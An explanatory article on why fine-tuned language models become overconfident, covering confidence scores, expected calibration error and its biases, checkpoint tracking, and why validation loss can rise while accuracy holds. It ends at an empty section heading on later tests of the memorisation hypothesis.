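# Overconfidence in fine-tuned language models: why confidence in wrong answers and calibration error rise during training

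## What do confidence, calibration and overconfidence mean for a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning a language model means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for one task. Developers usually track two measures as they do this, both on questions kept out of the training. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, and loss is high when the model gives the true answer a low probability. Often accuracy levels off and stays level, while loss falls for a time and then rises for the rest of the run.

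In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) described training a model on multiple-choice science questions for a machine-learning contest on Kaggle. On the third pass through the data, the loss on unseen questions jumped, but the contest's accuracy score, which gives credit for ranking the right option among the top three, kept improving. Their explanation was that the model had memorised the training questions and was now giving very high probabilities to all its choices, including the wrong ones. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, when it was trained on questions whose answers it already knew. Accuracy on the test questions stopped rising after about 200 training steps, while confidence kept going up.

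So the usual diagnosis is overconfidence. That word covers several different conditions, though, and "confidence" itself can mean at least four different measurements.

### Fine-tuning, epochs, checkpoints and LoRA

During fine-tuning, the training program goes through the dataset in small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right answers in that batch a little more probable. Each adjustment is a step, and each full pass through the data is an epoch. With 1,000 examples in batches of 10, an epoch takes 100 steps, and after three epochs the model has trained on every example three times. The validation loss is the loss on a set of examples that the model never trains on.

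A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one moment of training. The fine-tuning service in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide saves one at the end of each epoch, records its validation loss and accuracy, and keeps the last three, in case the model improves early and then starts memorising. (OpenAI is winding that service down and has closed it to new users.)

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) left each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and added the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA and training changes only B and A. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together, at a thickness (or "rank") of 8, hold about 65,500. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. On GPT-3, OpenAI's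 175-billion-parameter model, LoRA cut the size of a checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, although running the model still requires the original weights.

Many of the experiments on overconfidence use LoRA, so one might suspect that LoRA causes the effect. Howard and Whitaker wondered about this too, then heard from people who had seen the same curves with full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, the two methods also learned about equally well on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too big for the capacity of its added matrices.

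### One question, from logits to loss

A multiple-choice question asks in which form silicon most commonly occurs in nature: (A) metallic element, (B) sulfide, (C) fluoride or (D) oxide. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An evaluator picks out the logits of the four letters. For illustration, suppose they are 0.5 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.0 for C and 2.0 for D.

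The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four:

probability of option k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

Here the four exponentials are 1.65, 2.72, 1.00 and 7.39, which add up to 12.76. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 13% for A, 21% for B, 8% for C and 58% for D. The chosen answer is D, the option with the highest probability, and the model's confidence is that probability, 58%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, while doubling every logit doubles the gaps and raises D's probability to 83% without changing the chosen answer.

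Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the *true* answer, averaged over questions. (Its full name is negative log-likelihood, and many papers call it cross-entropy.) D is correct, so the loss on this question is −ln 0.58, or about 0.55. If B had been correct, the loss would have been about 1.55. If the model gave the true answer to another question a probability of 0.3%, the loss on that question would be 5.8, more than ten times the loss on the silicon question. Accuracy depends only on whether the top option is right, so the loss and accuracy curves can diverge.

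Papers on language models often report perplexity instead of loss. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as e raised to the average loss per token. Perplexity carries the same information as the loss on a more intuitive scale. A model that always splits its probability evenly among four options, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4, and a model that is always certain of the correct option has a perplexity of 1.

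### What calibration requires

Is 58% the right confidence for the silicon question? Nobody can tell from one question. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and the standard definition, in the form used by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence can take any value and hardly any two answers share the same one. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Most papers report expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

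A calibrated model still makes confident mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers given at 90% confidence, it should get about 100 wrong, and if it got only 20 wrong, it would be underconfident. A single confident mistake is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model is calibrated.

The same is true, though less obviously, of average confidence on wrong answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 60%. Per 1,000 answers, it makes 50 errors in the first half and 200 in the second, and its average confidence across those 250 errors is 66%. This seemingly high figure follows directly from the model's perfect calibration and its mix of answers.

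### Three complaints that go by one name

Strictly, a model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy, either on average over all its answers or within some range of confidence. People also call a model overconfident when it gives particular wrong answers with high confidence. Sometimes the problem is actually ranking, where the model's confidence fails to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

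Any of these can occur alone. Here are three invented models, each answering 100 questions.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50, all at 90% | 50, all at 40% | 65% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Y | 90, all at 91% | 10, all at 81% | 90% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Z | 50, all at 50% | 50, all at 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

Model X is overconfident by 15 percentage points on average, but all its errors have a confidence of 40%, so a user who discarded every answer below 50% would catch them all. Model Y's average confidence equals its accuracy, and it also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but anyone who saw one of its wrong answers at 81% would probably believe it. Model Z meets the formal definition of calibration, but its confidence is useless for finding mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration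 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point with a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. They add that raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, so a ranking measure can fail to detect the inflation that fine-tuning is supposed to cause.

For the training chart at the start, the strict sense of overconfidence should be checked first. If accuracy holds at 70% while average confidence rises from 72% to 90%, the average gap grows from 2 points to 20, which could not happen with a calibrated model. If confidence had started at 55%, the rise to 70% would have narrowed the gap.

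Published work mixes these meanings. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) uses "calibration" for how well a score ranks good outputs above bad ones, and "relative overconfidence" for an output whose score rose during fine-tuning while its quality fell. In one of its examples, a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. It answered correctly with a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning, and wrongly with a score of 0.70 afterwards. A high score on one wrong answer does not establish whether the model's scores are too high overall.

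### Four kinds of confidence score

The silicon example used the probability of an option letter. This is the simplest score to read, but it still depends on small choices, such as whether the software treats the space before the letter as part of the letter's token or as a separate token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared these two conventions on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Attaching the space to the letter cut the ECE of the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 7.4 points to 1.7. The instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained further to follow requests, had an ECE of about 20 points either way.

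A longer answer has no single letter to look up, so researchers combine the probabilities of its tokens. Multiplying them would tend to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers commonly use the geometric mean, which is one divided by the answer's perplexity. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Each probability also depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and changed only the prompt in which it scored them. The average score was 14.9% after the bare question and 73.2% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The scores were below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set under the bare question and above it in all 20 under the original prompt, so the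 same answers looked underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt.

Another approach ignores the probabilities and samples several answers to the same question. If seven out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%. This works even when a company does not expose its model's probabilities. But a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten answers, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), which classifies the field's methods, cautions that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

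Finally, an evaluator can ask the model how confident it is, and have it give a percentage or pick a phrase from a scale such as "very low" to "very high". Chatbot users see only this kind of confidence, and in small models it carries little information about whether an answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when given a plain request for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In a hybrid method called P(True), the evaluator asks the model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence.

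How far apart can these scores be on the same model? Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, computed ECE from several of them on MMLU. These are their results for three instruction-tuned models in chat format, in percentage points:

| Model | Letter probability | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
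| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 23.3 | 51.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.2 | 21.4 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.5 | 31.8 | 67.7 | 45.6 |

Llama is better calibrated than Qwen by letter probability but worse by P(True). The large numbers in the last two columns need care because, for every score except letter probability, the model had to rate all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that said "90%" each time would therefore have an ECE of 65 points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE of 16 to 27 points for stated confidence and 3 to 11 for token probabilities, but the token probabilities had already been rescaled to fit the models' actual accuracy, which makes them look better calibrated.

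Calibration figures based on different kinds of score are therefore not comparable, and figures based on the same kind may not be either. *Mind the Gap* reports an ECE of about 20 points for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report 42, although both use letter probabilities on MMLU. Chat format explains little of the difference, since the second figure is still 38 without it. Comparing checkpoints avoids most of this problem if the evaluator uses the same prompt and the same kind of score each time. Even then, whether confidence rises or falls across checkpoints can depend on which score is used. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, fine-tuning tended to raise token probabilities relative to the quality of the answers, and to lower agreement between samples.

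## How is expected calibration error measured and tracked across epochs?

To compute expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins that are each ten points wide, so that an answer at 83% lands with all the others between 80% and 90%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin, then add up to the ECE:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

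The sum runs over all the bins, n is the total number of answers, and the vertical bars drop the sign of each gap.

### Two checkpoints with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers the same 100 held-out questions at an early and a late checkpoint, and gets 80 right both times.

| Checkpoint | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in bin | Gap (points) | Adds to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
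| Early | 95% | 50 | 48 | 96.0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Early | 75% | 30 | 22 | 73.3% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Early | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Late | 99% | 90 | 75 | 83.3% | 15.7 | 14.1 |
| Late | 75% | 10 | 5 | 50.0% | 25.0 | 2.5 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 1.0 to 16.6 points, and average confidence on the 20 wrong answers rises from 64.5% to 93%, while accuracy stays the same. Most of the late ECE comes from the 99% confidence bin. Its gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller than the other bin's, but it holds nine tenths of the answers.

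A reliability diagram plots the same figures, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a bar or point for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The early checkpoint has points at (50, 50), (75, 73) and (95, 96), all on or near the diagonal. The late checkpoint has points at (75, 50) and (99, 83), both well below it.

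As Guo and colleagues pointed out, the usual reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. The point at (75, 50) therefore looks like the worst failure in the example, although it represents only ten answers. A small histogram of confidence under the diagram shows the bin sizes. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) also advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence instead of its centre, and draws error bars. With five right out of ten, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, so that bin alone is weak evidence of miscalibration.

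### Where ECE misleads

The early checkpoint's ECE of 1.0 is partly luck. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that gives the same confidences on 100 questions. Of its 20 answers at 50% confidence, the number correct would differ from ten by about 1.8 on average, in either direction. ECE ignores the sign of these errors, so they add up across bins instead of cancelling. Over the three bins, this model would average an ECE of 4.9 points. With the late checkpoint's confidences it would average 1.9 points, because the number of correct answers varies less at 99% confidence. Sampling noise alone would therefore make ECE fall as confidence rises, and the late checkpoint's ECE of 16.6 is far more than noise could explain.

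Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this upward bias with simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Reliably telling a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one took more than 10,000 answers when the error was 2 points, and with fewer than 500 answers it was possible only when the error exceeded 10 points. They used a root-mean-square version of calibration error, so the thresholds for ordinary ECE may differ somewhat. Many fine-tuning experiments use test sets of a few hundred questions, where a 3-point change is weak evidence that calibration has changed.

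The number of bins can also push the measured error up or down. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. On an image classifier whose confidences they had already corrected, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 2 points, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. In a small sample, though, finer bins hold fewer answers each, which makes the estimate noisier. On synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ordinary ECE varied by up to 2 points as the number of bins went from 5 to 50.

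Binning can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the bin from 90% to 100% holds 50 answers at 91% confidence, all of them right, and 50 answers at 99%, of which 45 are right. The first group is underconfident by 9 points and the second overconfident by 9, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so it adds nothing to ECE. Kumar and colleagues showed that for any fixed set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 49 points.

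Equal-width bins can hide changes in confidence, especially in fine-tuned models, because most of their answers fall in the top bin. With ten bins, 91% and 99.99% fall in the same bin, so a model's confidence can rise from one to nearly the other without any answer changing bins. The lowest bins can also be empty. If confidence is computed only over the options of a four-option question, the chosen answer always has at least 25% of the probability, so no answer can fall in the bottom two bins.

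Calibration errors can also cancel out across subjects. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and law questions, all with 80% confidence, and gets 95% of the history questions and 65% of the law questions right. Its ECE is zero. Using more bins would not reveal the errors, because bins group answers only by confidence. Computing ECE separately for each subject would, if there are enough questions.

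An ECE of zero does not make a model's confidence useful either. Any model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence, like Model Z earlier, has an ECE of zero. *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines* (Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) describes a more extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs how common each class is, which makes it calibrated but no more accurate than guessing.

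Finally, ECE can improve without any change in confidence. If a model gives every answer at 90% confidence while its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, ECE falls from 20 points to 10. This can easily happen in the first epoch, when the model is still learning the task. Someone who looked only at the ECE curve might think training had made the model more cautious.

### Signed gap, adaptive ECE, classwise ECE and Brier score

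The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. It needs no bins, and its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE does not. In the example, it rises from 0.0 to +16.6.

The late signed gap equals the late ECE because the model is overconfident in every bin, so there are no opposite errors to cancel and merging the bins changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues propose a related measure that sorts the answers by confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, and takes the largest absolute value of that total divided by n, the number of answers. This "Kolmogorov–Smirnov" error equals ECE whenever all the errors point the same way. Many of the problems with binning therefore disappear for a model that is overconfident throughout. An evaluator can check for such consistent overconfidence by comparing ECE with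 the signed gap. If they differ by a lot, the cause is probably underconfidence at some confidence levels or bins that are too small.

Adaptive ECE uses the same formula as ordinary ECE but sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of answers. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) gives the crowding of answers at high confidence as the reason for this. If most answers have confidence above 90%, adaptive bins divide that range finely and place few bins in the nearly empty regions below. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count bins consistently less biased than equal-width ones. However, the edges move from one checkpoint to the next, so the same bin may cover a different confidence range in each diagram.

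Classwise ECE looks at every option, including the ones that the model did not choose. For each option, the evaluator bins the probabilities that the model gave to it and compares them with how often it was the true answer, then averages over the K options:

classwise ECE = (1/K) Σ over options Σ over bins (answers in bin / n) × |frequency − average probability|

On multiple-choice questions, classwise ECE can reveal a preference for a letter. Suppose that at 80% confidence a model is right 65% of the time when it picks A and 95% of the time when it picks B. Ordinary ECE pools the letters, so these errors may cancel out. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* notes that averaging across classes can hide one badly calibrated option among several good ones. Classwise ECE also makes little sense when the "classes" are the tens of thousands of tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

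The Brier score avoids bins altogether. In the full version, which Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, give in their survey, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the true option's probability and 0 from every other option's, squares the results, adds them up and averages over questions. A simpler version uses only the chosen answer:

Brier score = average of (confidence − 1 if right, or − 0 if wrong)²

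A wrong answer at 99% confidence scores 0.98 and a right one scores 0.0001. In the example, the simpler score rises from 0.128 to 0.178 (lower is better). This score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a remainder that is small only when the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The squared calibration error rises from 0.000 to 0.028 and the remainder from 0.128 to 0.150, so nearly half of the increase comes from worse separation, which ECE cannot detect. The always-average model does badly on this score, getting 0.21 at 70% accuracy, all of it from the remainder.

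### Estimates with less bias, or without bins

One way to deal with the upward bias is to subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took a correction from weather forecasting and applied it to the squared calibration error. For a bin with average confidence c, accuracy a and m answers, the corrected term is

(c − a)² − a(1 − a) / (m − 1)

The term after the minus sign estimates how large the squared gap would be through chance alone. Weighting the corrected squared gaps by bin size, adding them up and taking the square root gives 15.5 points for the late checkpoint, compared with 16.8 without the correction. For the early checkpoint, the sum is slightly negative and is best read as zero, so its 100 answers give no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues proved that with this method, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather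 than in proportion to the number of bins as it does without the correction. The proof covers the squared error. For ordinary ECE, they offer a similar correction that works well in their experiments but has no such guarantee.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a different fix, called ECE-sweep. It starts with two equal-count bins and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The method assumes that a model should be right more often when it is more confident, so the first dip is probably noise, and finer bins would only measure more of it. In their simulations, ECE-sweep had the lowest bias for models as miscalibrated as real image classifiers, while the subtraction method did better for perfectly calibrated ones. A fine-tuning run may start nearly perfectly calibrated and end as miscalibrated as those classifiers, so neither method is clearly right for the whole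 curve. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

ECE can also jump between two checkpoints after a tiny shift in the logits, because answers at 79.9% and 80.1% confidence fall into different bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem in the exact definition, which uses no bins. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a true ECE of 0. If its right answers move to 70.1% and its wrong ones to 69.9%, the true ECE rises to about 42 points, because each confidence level then contains only right or only wrong answers.

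*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) replaces the bins with a smooth average. Each answer counts most at its own confidence and less at confidences further away, so the score doesn't jump when an answer's confidence changes slightly. The method picks the smoothing width automatically. Błasiok and Nakkiran also released relplot, a Python package that computes the score and draws a matching reliability diagram.

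Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate the squared calibration error with no bins or widths to choose. Their method, "rankECE", sorts the answers by confidence and gives each one a residual, which is correctness (1 or 0) minus confidence. It then multiplies each residual by the next one in the list and averages the products. In a calibrated model, neighbouring residuals are unrelated, so the products average out to zero. In an overconfident model, the residuals tend to be negative, and the product of two negatives is positive, so the average rises above zero. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true value, but it can be too low if accuracy changes sharply between neighbouring confidences. The paper also restates a proof that no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every conceivable model, however many answers it uses, so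 some assumption of smoothness is unavoidable.

The other proposal, from Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, starts from the question of how much a model would gain if someone relabelled its confidences, for example by replacing every 99% with 83%. A calibrated model would gain nothing. V-ECE learns the relabelling from four fifths of the answers and measures the gain on the remaining fifth, then rotates until every answer has had its turn. A relabelling that has merely learned noise brings no gain on fresh answers, so the estimate tends to be too low, where ordinary ECE tends to be too high. V-ECE also splits the total into overconfidence and underconfidence. (With bins, the same split gives 0.5 and 0.5 points for the early checkpoint in the example, and 16.6 and 0 for the late one.)

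Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 two-class classifiers, using simulated labels so that they knew the true error. Most of the methods that fit and score on the same answers overestimated the ordinary, absolute-gap error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy, and methods that fit and score on the same answers were better than V-ECE at ranking models by that error, which is the task when comparing checkpoints. The classifiers worked on tabular data, not language, so the results may not carry over exactly, but they are a decent argument for keeping adaptive ECE for routine use and checking any important result with a less biased estimator.

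### A procedure for tracking checkpoints

Before training starts, the evaluator sets aside a group of questions that the model will never train on and chooses the number of bins and the rule for drawing them. Every checkpoint is then tested on all of these questions, with the same bin settings and exactly the same prompt, including spacing. A thousand questions are enough to show a 15-point rise in calibration error clearly, but probably not a 2-point rise.

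The evaluator also has to choose which probabilities to use, and report the choice. The earlier silicon example renormalised over the options, turning only the four letters' logits into probabilities. The alternative is to use each letter's probability over the whole vocabulary. The two measures can change very differently early in training. Suppose a base model gives 30% to "D", 20% to the other three letters together, and 50% to tokens that are not options, such as the first word of a sentence. Its confidence in D is 30% over the whole vocabulary and 60% over the options. After one epoch it has learned to reply with a letter, and the four letters share 99% of the probability in the same proportions as before. Whole-vocabulary confidence has nearly doubled, to 59%, while confidence over the options is still 60%, because the model has learned only the answer format. Renormalising keeps this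 effect out of the curve, and logging the letters' total probability as well shows when the model has learned the format.

Each ECE needs an interval around it, and the standard way to compute one is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws n questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recomputes ECE, and does this about 1,000 times, the number that Kumar and colleagues used. To compare two checkpoints, the evaluator should use the same drawn questions for both and record the difference in ECE each time, because both checkpoints then share much of the random variation in which questions were drawn. The bootstrap measures spread but does not address bias. To address bias, Lane describes a variant called consistency resampling, which draws the confidences from the data but generates new right-or-wrong outcomes from an assumed calibration curve. If that curve is the diagonal, the result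 is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, like the 4.9 and 1.9 points above. Plotting this floor under the ECE curve makes the curve much harder to misread.

Resampling questions cannot show how much the result depends on one particular training run. Measuring that requires repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the training examples. Measuring only after the last epoch would also be risky, because a score can change a lot between epochs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured ranking quality after each of ten epochs, using a score on which 1 means a perfect ordering of outputs and 0 a random one. The score fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

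At each checkpoint, the log should include accuracy, ECE, the signed gap and AUROC, with loss and average confidence recorded separately for right and wrong answers. An overall average can hide which group a change comes from. Mukhoti and colleagues tracked an image classifier this way through 350 epochs. Its average test loss began to climb after epoch 150, and the wrong answers caused all of the increase, while loss on the right answers was still falling.

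The last entry is the fitted temperature, the number that gives the lowest loss on held-out data when all the logits are divided by it. It is useful here as a measurement, even if no one uses it to correct the model. A value of 1 means the logits are about the right size, and a value above 1 means they are too large and the model is overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that it rose throughout the training of an image classifier. Fitting it takes a fraction of a second once the logits are saved.

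### Reading the measures together

For the two checkpoints above, most of the log looks like this. The temperatures assume that every question has two options.

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence, right answers | 83.9% | 97.5% |
| Average confidence, wrong answers | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| ECE | 1.0 points | 16.6 points |
| Signed gap | 0.0 points | +16.6 points |
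| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Fitted temperature | 0.97 | 2.9 |

Confidence has risen on both right and wrong answers, but twice as much on the wrong ones, and the gap in confidence between them has shrunk from 19 points to under 5. The fall in AUROC confirms that confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Dividing the logits by 2.9 would bring average confidence back down, but with two options it would not change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC would stay the same. Rescaling therefore cannot restore the information the late checkpoint has lost about which of its answers are wrong.

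Other combinations call for other readings:

| Change between checkpoints | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and AUROC steady; confidence, ECE and temperature up | The logits have grown across the board, and one temperature should undo most of the error |
| Accuracy up, average confidence steady, ECE down | Accuracy has caught up with confidence that was already too high |
| ECE up, signed gap near zero | Some confidence levels are overconfident and others underconfident, or the bins are too small |
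| ECE down, AUROC falling towards 0.5 | Confidence is drifting towards the same value for every answer |
| Signed gap below zero and rising | The model is underconfident, and the growth in confidence is an improvement so far |

Average confidence on wrong answers can change between checkpoints even when the model's confidence in each remaining mistake stays the same, because the set of questions it gets wrong changes. Suppose a model gets 20 questions wrong, ten at 90% confidence and ten at 50%, for an average of 70%. By the next checkpoint, it has corrected the ten at 50%, while its answers and confidence on the other ten are unchanged. Its average confidence on wrong answers is now 90%. Averaging only over the questions that the model got wrong at both checkpoints removes this effect.

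## How can validation loss rise while accuracy holds?

Loss and accuracy can diverge because accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest, whereas the loss on a single answer has no upper limit. A wrong pick on a four-option question lowers accuracy by the same amount at any confidence. But if the other three options share the remaining probability equally, the loss is 5.7 at 99% confidence, 8.0 at 99.9% and 10.3 at 99.99%, rising by 2.3 with each extra nine. On a right answer, going from 99% to 99.99% lowers the loss by only 0.01, because it was already close to its minimum of zero.

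Rising confidence alone can make loss fall and then rise again while accuracy stays fixed. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right and gives all of them the same confidence. Its loss is 0.81 at 60% confidence, falls to a minimum of 0.72 at 80%, where confidence equals accuracy, and then rises to 0.86 at 95% and 1.15 at 99%.

### The loss of the two checkpoints

In the worked example, the early and late checkpoints both got 80 of 100 questions right, but ECE rose from 1.0 to 16.6 points. To compute their loss, assume again that every question has four options and that the model splits the remaining probability evenly among the three it didn't choose. If the model gives a wrong answer with 99% confidence, the true answer gets a third of 1%, so the loss on that question is −ln(0.01/3) ≈ 5.70.

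| Checkpoint | Confidence | Right answers | Loss on each | Wrong answers | Loss on each | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 48 | 0.05 | 2 | 4.09 | 10.7 |
| Early | 75% | 22 | 0.29 | 8 | 2.48 | 26.2 |
| Early | 50% | 10 | 0.69 | 10 | 1.79 | 24.8 |
| Late | 99% | 75 | 0.01 | 15 | 5.70 | 86.3 |
| Late | 75% | 5 | 0.29 | 5 | 2.48 | 13.9 |

Dividing by 100 questions gives an average loss of 0.62 for the early checkpoint and 1.00 for the late one. The average loss on right answers falls from 0.20 to 0.03, and the average loss on wrong answers rises from 2.30 to 4.90. Although there are four times as many right answers, they lower the total loss by only 13.5, while the 20 wrong answers raise it by 52. The late checkpoint would have had a lower average loss, 0.72, if it had given every answer 80% confidence.

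### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers described this pattern in image classifiers before it became familiar in language models. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. When they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, by a factor of ten at epoch 250, test error and test loss both dropped immediately. The loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. The network had overfitted, which made its probabilities worse even as it chose the right category more often.

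In the network that Mukhoti and colleagues tracked, the misclassified images caused the whole rise in test loss. Test loss and ECE both began rising just after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. The team also tracked entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many categories and low when it concentrates it on one. Entropy fell throughout training on right and wrong images alike. On the misclassified images, this growing certainty left less probability for the true category.

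The set of images the network gets wrong can change during training, which could account for some of the increase on misclassified images. It can't account for the rise in the overall average, because that average always covers the same test images.

### Howard and Whitaker's fine-tuning runs

In 2023, Howard and Whitaker saw the same divergence while fine-tuning on five-option science questions, but they first noticed the training loss. It fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, and hardly moved in between. They suspected a bug in the popular training software they were using, until other developers reported the same sudden drops with their own code. They kept hearing that the cause was overfitting, which seemed impossible at first because the model would have to recognise a question after training on it once.

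Howard and Whitaker tested this in a two-epoch run. The learning rate climbed over the first tenth of each epoch and then declined, and the questions came in the same order both times. If a model remembers a question better when the learning rate is high, the training loss in the second epoch should depend on the rate at which each question first appeared. The results roughly matched this prediction. The loss did not drop at the very start of the second epoch, because the model had first trained on those questions at a low rate. It then plunged when the run reached questions from the high-rate period. Towards the end, where the rate had been low again, the loss rose, which neither researcher could remember seeing before at a reasonable learning rate.

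The validation loss rose while the training loss fell sharply, then recovered later in the epoch. Their explanation is that the model learned to be nearly certain from a run of questions it had memorised, and stayed too certain until it reached questions it remembered less well.

In the run where validation loss jumped in the third epoch but the contest score kept improving, the learning rate followed a single decay across all three epochs. The model's confidence on the training questions also became very high only in the third epoch. This fits the hypothesis, but the run also used a higher LoRA rank, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate schedule.

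The companion piece to Howard and Whitaker's post has a cleaner comparison. Whitaker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on coding instructions, either for three epochs on 5,000 examples or for one epoch on 15,000. The number of steps was the same and the learning rate was constant. The sudden drops appeared only in the run that repeated its data. In another pair of runs, the validation loss got worse almost as soon as the data began to repeat at the higher learning rate, but hardly suffered until the third epoch at the lower one. (All the experiments in the piece, and a few others, cost two dollars in rented computing.)

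A reader commenting on that piece raised the good objection that a model keeps no record of how confident it was on its last ten questions, so it is unclear why confidence on memorised questions should raise its confidence on new ones. This can happen only through the weights, if the updates that make training answers nearly certain also enlarge the logits on other questions. The hypothesis therefore makes two claims, that the model memorises after one exposure and that memorising makes it overconfident on other questions. The experiments with steps and schedules mostly bear on the first claim.

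### Later tests of the memorisation hypothesis

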